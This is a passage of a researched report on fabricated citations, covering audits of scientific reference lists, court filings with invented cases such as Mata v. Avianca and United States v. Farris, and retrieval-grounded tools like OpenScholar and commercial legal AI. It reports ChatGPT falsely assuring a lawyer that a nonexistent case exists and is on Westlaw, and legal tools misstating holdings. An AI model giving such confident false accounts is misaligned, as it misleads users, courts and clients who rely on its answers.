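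Lost spaces also made real titles impossible to match, and the software sometimes extracted pieces of tables or captions as references. İlter traced all 939 citations behind the 17.0%. The new audit automatically confirmed 652 as real works, and 208 matched no entry in any bibliography, as one would expect of table fragments. Another 42 were real works with metadata errors, items such as web pages, or entries that the software could not check. İlter reviewed the last 37 by hand, found no fabrication, and now considers none of the 939 fabricated.

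The January audit also missed every real fabrication. It extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contain a third of all the references and nine of the 13 fabricated ones. The statistics for individual papers can't be reproduced from the archived data, which count those 16 papers as having a rate of zero. The period over which the rate had seemed stable was four and a half months, not the 16 months reported. İlter has withdrawn the claim of a stable rate, along with projections of how errors would accumulate.

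For the new audit, İlter extracted 9,281 references from the LaTeX source files used to typeset all 50 papers. The software now records "not found" separately from "not checked", so a database that fails to respond no longer counts against a reference. The software confirmed 8,645 references, and İlter judged 326 doubtful ones individually, with an AI assistant preparing the verdicts. Of the 9,012 scholarly references that could be checked, 13 were fabricated.

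The new figure has weaknesses too. No second person checked the verdicts, and for 280 of the 326, İlter relied on the record the software had found and did not search separately. The reported 95% interval, 0.08% to 0.25%, is probably too narrow, because the formula treats references as independent, although 11 of the 13 fabrications come from two papers. Without the worst paper, the rate would be about 0.07%. Counting papers instead of references gives a higher rate, since four of the 50 surveys, or 8%, contain at least one fabrication.

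Other audits vary in how vulnerable they are to the January errors. The biomedical figures come from structured files, so broken PDF text does not affect them. On arXiv, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* used source files for 61% of papers and PDFs for the rest, but subtracting the normal failure rate removes extraction errors as long as they don't become more common. Audits of conference proceedings often have only PDFs to work from, so the accuracy of their figures depends on how well people check the results afterwards.

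### Computer-science conferences

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports the clearest rise in fabricated references in conference papers. It covers all 17,842 papers from six meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language technology, in 2024 and 2025. The researchers used software to flag references that mention arXiv or one of these venues but whose titles have no close match in the databases, then checked these by hand, stopping at the first fabrication in each paper. They found 20 affected papers in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting, had 154, or 3.7% of its papers.

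Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences from before and after chatbots arrived. They found no references to nonexistent titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers, with at least one at each conference. The count includes references to real papers with reworded titles. All four conferences required authors to disclose any use of AI, but no paper disclosed using it for citations.

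A larger audit, *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller rise. It checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025, and confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 papers (1.07%). The rate in 2025 was 81% above the 2020 to 2024 average, whereas the share of affected papers at the language-technology conferences rose ninefold in a year. Part of the difference may be that *GhostCite* also counts severe metadata errors, which people made long before 2022, so its starting level is higher.

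*Testing Our Foundations* found 30 fabricated references in 14 computing-education papers. At the field's largest American conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one. The researchers also examined 828 references whose author lists seemed to disagree with the publisher's records. The most common cause, which produced 229 false alarms, was that the publisher's database had garbled the citing paper's reference list, although the printed list was correct.

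In all these audits, people threw out most of what the software had flagged:

| Audit | Flagged by software | Confirmed by people | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 | 29% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 | 10% |
| İlter, corrected audit | 49 references | 5 | 10% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 references | 30 | 6% |

The definitions differ, so the rows don't rank the software. But treating every flagged reference as fabricated would have overstated the problem by a factor of three to fifteen. In İlter's case, the flags also missed eight of the 13 fabrications, because their titles resembled real ones closely enough to count as partial matches. Checking Xu and colleagues' 2,530 references by hand took sixteen people about a month. Sakai and colleagues found a simple way to set priorities, which is to start with the papers that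 have several flags. Only 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained a fabrication, compared with 61% of those with four and all of those with nine or more.

People confirmed GPTZero's list of fabricated references in NeurIPS 2025 papers by hand, while the other audit of the conference reports what its software flagged. Shmatko and colleagues say on the same page that the 100 references on GPTZero's list come from 51 papers and from 53, so accounts differ, but either number is about 1% of the papers scanned. Ansari, who uses 53, found that 92% of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references and the others had between four and 13.

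Russinovich and colleagues, who put the share of papers with at least two likely fabrications at one in twenty, used software that follows up doubtful references with a web search. They found the same share at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, and some likely fabrications even in award-winning papers. If people rejected as many of these flags as they did in the audits above, the true share would be much lower. The web search should remove many false alarms, but the same software wrongly flagged about half of the genuine references in a small test by Badalova and Mayr, which also covered lesser errors. The strongest result may be the price of about four cents per paper for one scan of a whole conference. At that rate, scanning the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would cost a little over $200, not counting the time of the people who check the flags.

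### Whose papers, and whose names

In all four collections in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the growth in references that can't be found came mainly from papers where they make up less than a tenth of the bibliography. In PubMed Central, the share of such papers grew by 1.4 percentage points, while the share with half or more missing grew by 0.02. So a few people who let a chatbot write everything probably don't account for most of the problem. A typical affected paper seems to have a mostly sound bibliography, to which someone added a few chatbot suggestions without checking them.

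Topaz and colleagues found 15 fabricated references in 11 papers published by one surgical journal in 2025, on subjects from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. All 11 papers had the same two core coauthors. CIDRAP reports that the researchers saw signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. They found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types. Reviews tend to have longer reference lists, which could explain some of the difference.

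Inexperienced authors are more likely to have fabricated references in their papers. The study behind the title-based estimate compared how many papers the last author, often the most senior one, had published up to 2022. The number was 62% lower for papers with fabricated references than for comparable papers on arXiv, 73% lower on SSRN and 27% lower in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references, perhaps because fewer people read the bibliography before submission. By 2025 the affected authors were publishing about as much as the others. The paper links this to AI's effect on productivity, but early-career authors would have caught up somewhat anyway.

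A journal's prestige offers limited protection against fabricated references. Rates are clearly lower in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, but between the two they vary from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

On arXiv, the names in fabricated references are 22% less likely than those in real references to match any known researcher. When they do match someone, that person has on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the researchers credited in comparable real references, and is somewhat more likely to have a male name. This fits the evidence that models recall prominent work best. The genuine references in the same papers also lean towards prominent researchers. If models suggested many of those too, they affect who gets credit much more than a count of fabrications would indicate.

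### What moderators, reviewers and publishers catch

A preprint server is the first place where someone could stop a fabricated reference. arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers 30,981 of these. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in the rejected submissions were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references still get through, because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects. This figure is a poor measure of how well moderators spot fabrications, because they don't set out to check reference lists. They reject papers for other faults, and those papers happen to have more fabricated references.

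Journals appear to let an even larger share through. The same researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and checked the published versions. They found that 85.3% of the preprints' fabricated references remained after peer review, editing and typesetting. Conference reviewers have less time and may do no better. The NeurIPS board said it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). Each paper on GPTZero's list had passed at least three reviewers.

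Papers with fabricated references are rarely corrected after publication. ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* reports Topaz's figure that 98.4% of the papers flagged in the Columbia audit remained uncorrected. Publishers had acted on about 45. Some publishers may not have known about the problem before the audit, so the share corrected could rise, but readers who write in to report errors had caught almost none of these papers. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better".

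Uncorrected references can also spread. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly an ACL 2024 paper by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. No such paper exists, but more than one published paper cites it. An author who copied that entry would have a fabricated reference without having used a language model, which is one reason Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties. Xu and colleagues found the same invalid reference in as many as 16 papers. Later audits can miss these shared errors. The title-based estimate, for example, accepts a reference as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title.

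The same false reference can appear in two papers without a model having learned it from the first. Ansari traced one entry on the NeurIPS list, "Neuralrgb-d", to the first version of an earlier preprint, and suggested that a model had learned the false reference from its training text. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA for the same kind of camera-tracking problem, so it seems more likely that the researchers reused a bibliography from their own earlier draft.

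Bienz and colleagues found that one of the nonexistent papers in their sample had been uploaded to ResearchGate, a site where anyone can open a profile and post documents. It had bulleted lists in place of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. The upload date was the submission deadline of the conference whose paper cited it, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers. A checker that accepts any matching web page would have passed the reference, though this doesn't prove that someone created the document to fit it.

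### Whether the reference matters

The NeurIPS board also told Goldman that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. This plausibly explains some entries, such as the one GPTZero later traced to a real paper by Mehdi Azabou. Hosseini, who has written with Resnik on why AI-fabricated citations are likely to persist, objects more generally that counts of fabricated references ignore whether a reference matters to the paper. An invented source for a commonplace remark in an introduction adds as much to the total as an invented trial cited to support a treatment recommendation.

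This is a fair criticism of every audit described here, because none of them reports what the fabricated references were used for. Finding out would require reading the citing sentences, and so far auditors have concentrated on establishing that the sources don't exist. Even a fabricated reference in a minor place shows that nobody opened the source, so readers may reasonably wonder about the rest of the list. That is a reason to check the paper more closely, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

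The objection is weaker for review articles, because their conclusions depend on the works they cite. The Columbia team also found the higher rate of fabricated references in these articles. One of the worst papers in that audit, published in a cancer journal in 2025, compares surgical techniques for connecting the ureters to a piece of bowel. According to CIDRAP, 60% of its 30 checked references were fabricated. Each fabricated reference was on the paper's narrow topic and carried the names of real urologists. A surgeon who used the paper to choose a technique would be relying largely on studies that were never done.

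## Fabricated authorities in court filings

Courts have a check against fabricated citations that scientific journals lack. The opposing side in a lawsuit has a reason to look for invented sources that few readers of a scientific paper have, because showing that a cited decision doesn't exist weakens the other party's argument. In the first widely known court case, the opposing side caught the fabrication within two weeks.

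### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. Judge Kevin Castel described what happened next in his June 2023 opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*.

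Schwartz's firm had a research subscription with limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue the point, then to provide case law, then to show him more cases. It generated summaries and excerpts, and he quoted from them without having the full text of any decision. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the document only for style and signed it, because Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court. They filed it on 1 March 2023. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. The court searched and could not find them either, and in April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

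The lawyers responded with excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. The best-known fake case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, combines real citation details with a fabricated opinion. Its Federal Reporter citation points to a page in an unrelated decision, its docket number belongs to another case, and one of the three real judges it names sits on a different appeals court. The opinion starts with a claim over one man's death, then describes another man who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. It also cites other nonexistent cases.

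Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. His first account suggested that this answer had reassured him before he filed. He later said he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fabricated. Castel counted the changing account against him. The answer was worthless as a check whenever he asked, because a chatbot is likely to confirm that a case is real in a conversation that already treats it as real.

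Schwartz had also tried a much better check, looking up *Varghese* by its citation. When he couldn't find it, he told himself that it might be unpublished or hard to get. But the citation was to a printed volume of the Federal Reporter, where any real decision would be easy to find.

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, largely because they had stood by the cases after Avianca and the court questioned them. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted in March what they had done.

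### What Charlotin's database counts

*AI Hallucination Cases*, the most widely used list of such matters, includes an Australian appeal from May 2023, slightly earlier than *Mata*, in which a man without a lawyer cited fictitious authorities. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and lecturer, started the list in April 2025 after finding little data on the problem for his classes. It held 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a study of how models handle missing legal authority. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

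The database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, mostly fake citations. Charlotin generally leaves out mere allegations, but includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. An entry can cover many errors. The one for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

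A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, the judge writes about it, the decision is public, and Charlotin or one of his correspondents finds the decision. Many false citations must therefore be missing. In US federal courts, for example, a lawyer whose opponent asks for sanctions has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and if the lawyer does so, there may be no decision to record. Coverage is also better for the United States, where court records are easier to get. The total is a count of decisions in which a judge noted a false citation, and nobody knows how many filings contain one.

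Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". The database can't show whether he is right, because it doesn't include the total number of filings that courts receive. But his opinion deserves some weight, because he has developed a citation checker and would benefit if the problem were bigger.

### Whether the numbers are falling

Robert reports that the database's figures fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

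Recent quarters always look low at first, because decisions take time to reach the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 on 29 December 2025. By October 2026 the database held 939 matters from before 2026, so Charlotin had added about 24% of them after that date. Late additions on that scale could eliminate the fall between the first and third quarters.

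The rate at which the database grows is a useful second measure, since it doesn't depend on when a court issued each decision:

| Date | Total | Added per day since the date above | Total reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | | Bloomberg Government |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 | Charlotin |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 | 4.8 | Demir |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.7 | Robert |

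This has slowed as well, so the fall is probably real, though smaller than it appears in the quarterly figures. Better models may be only part of the reason. Judges may write less often about something that no longer surprises them, and Charlotin, who told Bloomberg Government that the work was starting to feel "a bit too much", may search less now. Decisions also come months after the briefs they address. A brief filed in October 2025 can lead to an opinion in April 2026, so the newest models have hardly begun to affect the count.

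### Other counts

Lexis and Westlaw provide a rough check on Charlotin's count, because their editors attach a warning to opinions that discuss invented citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 889 such opinions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw on 5 June 2026, when Charlotin's count for the United States was 1,058. The federal court counts were fairly close, with 673 on Lexis, 645 on Westlaw and about 720 in Charlotin's database. Most of the difference was in state courts, where Lexis had 216, Westlaw had 152 and Charlotin had about 340.

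*Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) searched public decisions for phrases that judges use when they cannot verify an authority. Between January 2024 and 10 March 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 nonexistent cases in 111 decisions. Seven of the decisions date from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. They come from 42 courts and tribunals, so the total does not reflect only one or two vigilant judges.

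The count of 211 is a minimum, because in 54 of the 111 decisions the judge mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them. However, the courts found or presumed that AI was the source in only 82 decisions. They left the question open in the other 29, some of which may involve the kinds of citation error that existed before AI. Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator, is also building a citation checker, and Zheng's conclusion, unlike Charlotin's, would help sell one. But the count is based on published decisions that anyone can look up.

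A similar list kept by a British barrister, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in late October.

### Who files them

People without a lawyer account for most of the known cases, about 60% in the United States according to the UNC Law Library and 78.4% in Macintosh Zheng's Canadian count. Many of them use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer, and a neatly formatted list of cases gives them no hint that anything is wrong. These shares don't show how often each group's filings contain fabricated citations, since none of the counts includes the total number of documents each group files.

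In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, studied 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. She looked up the size of each of the 129 firms and public offices involved. Half were solo practices, and another 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than a thousand lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days.

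Pfefferkorn doesn't compare these shares with how much litigation small firms handle, so we can't conclude from them that small firms are careless. Small firms may write many of the briefs. Large firms are also more likely to have someone who checks citations before filing, so their lawyers could be using the same tools and getting the same false cases, but catching the errors before a judge sees them.

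Pfefferkorn's sample contained no prosecutors, but a British case has since involved one. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have chosen to use a chatbot.

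The software was identified in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six, and Lexis's in three. Lawyers pay for the Westlaw and Lexis tools partly because they expect them to be safer.

### Real cases cited for what they don't say

In October, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database (42%) involved a real authority cited for a proposition it does not support. Many of those filings also contained invented cases. In *Mata*, only one of the real authorities in the lawyers' filing fully supported the point it was cited for, and one other did so in part. The true rate is probably higher than 42%, because these errors are harder to notice than invented cases.

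The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how such an error gets into a brief. John Farris pleaded guilty to federal charges and appealed a finding that he had a leadership role in drug trafficking, which counted towards a longer sentence. The court appointed Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years of experience, to represent him at public expense. Howe had a staff member upload the trial court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which produced a first draft. He then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file. He filed the brief on 21 October 2025 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1572*).

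The brief's file was still named "CoCounsel Skill Results", which made the judges suspicious. When they read the brief, they found three quotations that do not appear in the sources cited. One was attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the other two to the court's own decisions in *Washington* and *Anthony*. The brief also said that the court in *Washington* had reversed a finding like the one against Farris, when the court had upheld it. The court in *Anthony* did overturn the finding, but over how to count participants, which was not relevant to Farris's case, and the defendant there had conceded that he was a supervisor.

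In February 2026 the court ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain how he had written the briefs. He admitted that he had not properly checked the draft.

Every authority in the three passages is genuine, but a text search would have exposed the false quotations. The reversed outcome in *Washington* was harder to catch because someone had to open the decision and read how it ended. The judges did read it, but the file name had already made them suspicious, and a lawyer can remove that warning by renaming the file.

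The error in a more recent matter, *Mercante v. Tarzia*, has the same origin. The slander suit began in federal court in New York in December 2024, according to the docket service PacerMonitor. Demir reports that in October 2026 the judge considered filings by someone who admitted relying on Westlaw's AI for statements of law and not checking them. Lawyers also use Westlaw to read the decisions themselves, so in both matters the company whose tool produced the error probably also provided the means of checking it.

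### Errors in judges' own orders

Demir notes that some documented cases involve judges' own orders. Bloomberg Government reports that in 2025 Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. A false authority can get into an order because someone in the judge's office used an AI tool or, as Pfefferkorn warns, because the judge took it from a party's brief.

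A fabricated citation is in one way riskier in a court order than in a brief. The other side sees a brief before the judge acts on it, but the parties usually see an order only after it has taken effect. The losing party then has to find the error and ask for a correction.

Published opinions also enter the databases that lawyers use to check citations. Castel attached the *Varghese* text to his opinion as an appendix, watermarked to warn readers not to cite it. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both included the full text at first and added links to its citations, which led to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm also mistakenly listed three of the fake cases in their own table of authorities, though they caught the error themselves.

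Both services have since occasionally linked an invented case to the real decision at the same citation. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a system to keep suspect citations from linking to anything. The precautions seem to have worked for *Varghese*, since only one other court has cited it, as an example of the danger.

### Who pays for the checking

Opposing lawyers do much of the checking that the filer skipped. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a case in which the plaintiff's lawyers filed several notices of correction, but the defendant had to point out that some of the errors it had found were still uncorrected. A recent New York State appellate opinion concerns a brief in which the plaintiff identified six nonexistent cases.

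Some lawyers who discover fake citations in an opponent's filings recover their costs. Avianca's lawyers did not ask for theirs, but an Illinois court ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute covered in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, recovery was limited to $10,000. Collecting the money can take further effort. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* concerns a New York lawyer who gave his opponents the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly, so the judge had to order him to pay.

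Nobody reimburses courts for the time they spend on fabricated citations. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, received a brief in which the only real case was one the other side had supplied. She wrote that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had "scant resources to spare" for finding such errors. In New York, magistrate judge Lee Dunst found that five cases in a motion didn't exist, and had to research lawyers' misconduct with AI when he should have been resolving a routine procedural question. In *Mata*, the clerk of an appeals court in another part of the country had to confirm that *Varghese* was not one of its rulings. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge and the clerks may be the only people able to check the citations.

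Clients can lose the most. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs before the court would decide his appeal. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports a harsher outcome in a trademark case, where a lawyer working alone three times filed documents with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations. The judge punished him by entering judgment against the company he was defending.

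Charlotin considers all this acceptable because the technology helps people who cannot afford a lawyer. He may be right that the benefits outweigh the harms overall, but the people who benefit from the tools are often not the ones who check the citations. Fee awards reduce that imbalance only when someone finds a false citation. A careful opponent now has to look up every case in every brief, and when all the cases are real, the opponent's own client pays for the time.

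## Writing from retrieved documents

Casetext said in 2023 that its legal tool CoCounsel "does not make up facts" (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). It said the tool would answer from reliable sources, such as a database of real law, or not answer at all. In 2025, the *Farris* brief, which began as a CoCounsel draft, misquoted three real sources.

Casetext's promise rests on retrieval grounding, in which software first searches a collection of documents and the model then writes from the results. Engineers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It addresses the main cause of invented references, because a model given the text of an obscure paper along with the question no longer has to rely on what it learned about the paper in training.

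### From a question to a cited answer

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions about scientific literature. Its code, models and document collection are public, so it is a good example to follow step by step.

To build OpenScholar's index, the developers cut 45 million open-access papers into 250-word blocks and attached the paper's title to each block, which gave 234 million passages. A small neural network converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. OpenScholar also searches an online catalogue and the web, but it gets only the abstracts of paywalled papers, and no later step can make up for a document it cannot reach. The search for the nearest passages returns results even when none of them is useful, so the model always has text to write from.

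Next, the software turns the question into a query. OpenScholar converts the question into numbers with the same network, and also has a model pick out keywords. A general chatbot first has to decide whether to search, and models differ in how often they do. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. When a model doesn't search, any references it gives come from memory and may be wrong or fabricated.

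A query can also miss what the question is about. Magesh and colleagues asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash. One tool, Ask Practical Law AI, retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, which a lawyer would have worked out before searching.

The system then ranks the passages by how well they match the query. An older method, BM25, scores the words that the query and the passage share, while newer methods compare the lists of numbers. Both can rank a similar but wrong document first. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real decision by a different judge. The plaintiff was named William Luther, and the short opinion uses the word "judge" nine times.

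To reduce such errors, OpenScholar has a second, larger network read the question and each passage together and score the match. Running that on 234 million passages would take far too long, so it sees only the hundred to a thousand candidates from the first search. This second ranking matters a lot. Without it, the citation score of OpenScholar's own small model fell from 47.9 to 28.2 out of 100. (The score combines two things: how often statements that need a source have one that supports them, and how often the citations given are relevant and necessary.)

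The problem is harder in law, because the best match for a question may be a rule that doesn't apply. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. One provision of the federal appellate rules sets a 30-day limit and matches the wording of the question almost perfectly, but the next provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who asked on day 40 and got the 30-day rule, correctly cited, would wrongly give up the appeal.

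Overruled law is difficult for a similar reason. The text of a decision stays the same after a court overrules it, so the model can't tell from the passage that the law has changed. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars, from *Arturo D.*, as good law, and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it. Legal databases keep separate flags for overruled cases, but using them badly can make errors harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written its text and leaves out any case with a red flag. If so, it removes the citation that would have led a lawyer to the problem.

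The top passages go into the model's input together with the question. OpenScholar supplies ten when the answer draws on several papers, with at most three from any one paper. When Asai and colleagues gave the small model Llama 3.1 8B ten passages instead of five, its answers became more correct. Beyond ten, both correctness and citations got worse, and the citation score dropped as low as 10. The model can accept far more text than that, so the limit is how well it uses the text. Larger models, and a small one with special training, handled the extra passages better.

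Finally, the model writes an answer and marks its statements with the numbers of the passages they are based on. Software can then fill in each reference from the record of the numbered passage, so the model never has to produce an author's name. But this step doesn't ensure that the sentence agrees with the passage. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court described the defendant's announcement that it would recognize players' rights in their digital creations. Westlaw's tool reported this as the court's own view, although the passage it cited makes clear that it was the defendant's. A model can also add something from memory to a sentence that carries a citation.

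To catch some of this, OpenScholar has the model write up to three critical comments on its own draft and search again if it notes that something is missing. The model then looks for statements that still need a citation.

### What OpenScholar's zero means

Asai and colleagues compared their system with three models that answered from memory and listed the titles they relied on. The figures are the share of cited papers that do not exist:

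| Model | Computer science | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no retrieval | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| OpenScholar's 8B model | 0% | 0% |

These are old models, and newer ones do better from memory. The zero should last, though, because it follows mostly from the design. If every citation is a number that points to a stored passage, a wrong number leads to the wrong paper, but the paper exists. (A stricter approach, which blocks the model from writing any reference outside a stored list, takes this idea further.)

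Giving GPT-4o retrieved passages raised its citation score, which measures how well citations support the claims, from about zero to 31.1 on computer-science questions. The full OpenScholar procedure raised it to 39.5. This is a large improvement, but many statements still lack proper support.

Readers may not notice citation errors. Scientists preferred answers from the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar to ones written by doctoral students and postdocs 70% of the time. They spent about five minutes on each comparison, enough to judge whether an answer is thorough and well organized but hardly enough to open its sources. The paper has since appeared in *Nature*, and its authors caution that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to Nature Asia (2026).

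### Three commercial legal tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the best-known test of legal research tools. They wrote or adapted 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research between March and May 2024, and graded every answer by hand. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with 85% of the grades in a sample.

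An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |

All three did better than GPT-4 working from memory. The two rates of 17% are misleadingly similar because Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, often failed to give a complete answer. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis's were hallucinated, compared with around 45% for each of the other two.

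The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the retrieved documents seemed relevant. Better search would therefore help Lexis more than Westlaw. Westlaw's tool several times stated the opposite of what a court had decided, as it did with the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States*.

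Both companies objected. The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company replied that this was the wrong tool and that the researchers should have used AI-Assisted Research, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The researchers had asked for access to that tool three times, and Thomson Reuters had refused. The company then gave them access, and they found that AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

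Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded for Thomson Reuters that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer. He suggested that the study had used types of question that customers rarely ask. This is a reasonable point, and Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions are not a representative sample of what lawyers ask. They wanted difficult questions, partly because lawyers need research for those. So 90% and 42% could both be right for their own sets of questions. But Dahn's statement doesn't include the questions or the grading rules, so the company's figure is hard to assess.

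LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, and that it had released an improved version of Lexis+ AI in late April, after the researchers ran their tests. It also explained its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". A linked citation leads to a document in the company's database, and an unlinked citation is one that the software could not validate. A missing link is therefore a warning that a lawyer can see at a glance. But the link to *People v. Lopez* worked, because the promise covers only whether the source exists.

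### Counting claims and counting answers

Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers in that test, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis. A longer answer has more chances to contain an error, so counting faulty answers penalizes tools that write more. To address this, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) splits each answer into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. It reports both the share of claims that the evidence contradicts or does not support and the share of answers with at least one such claim.

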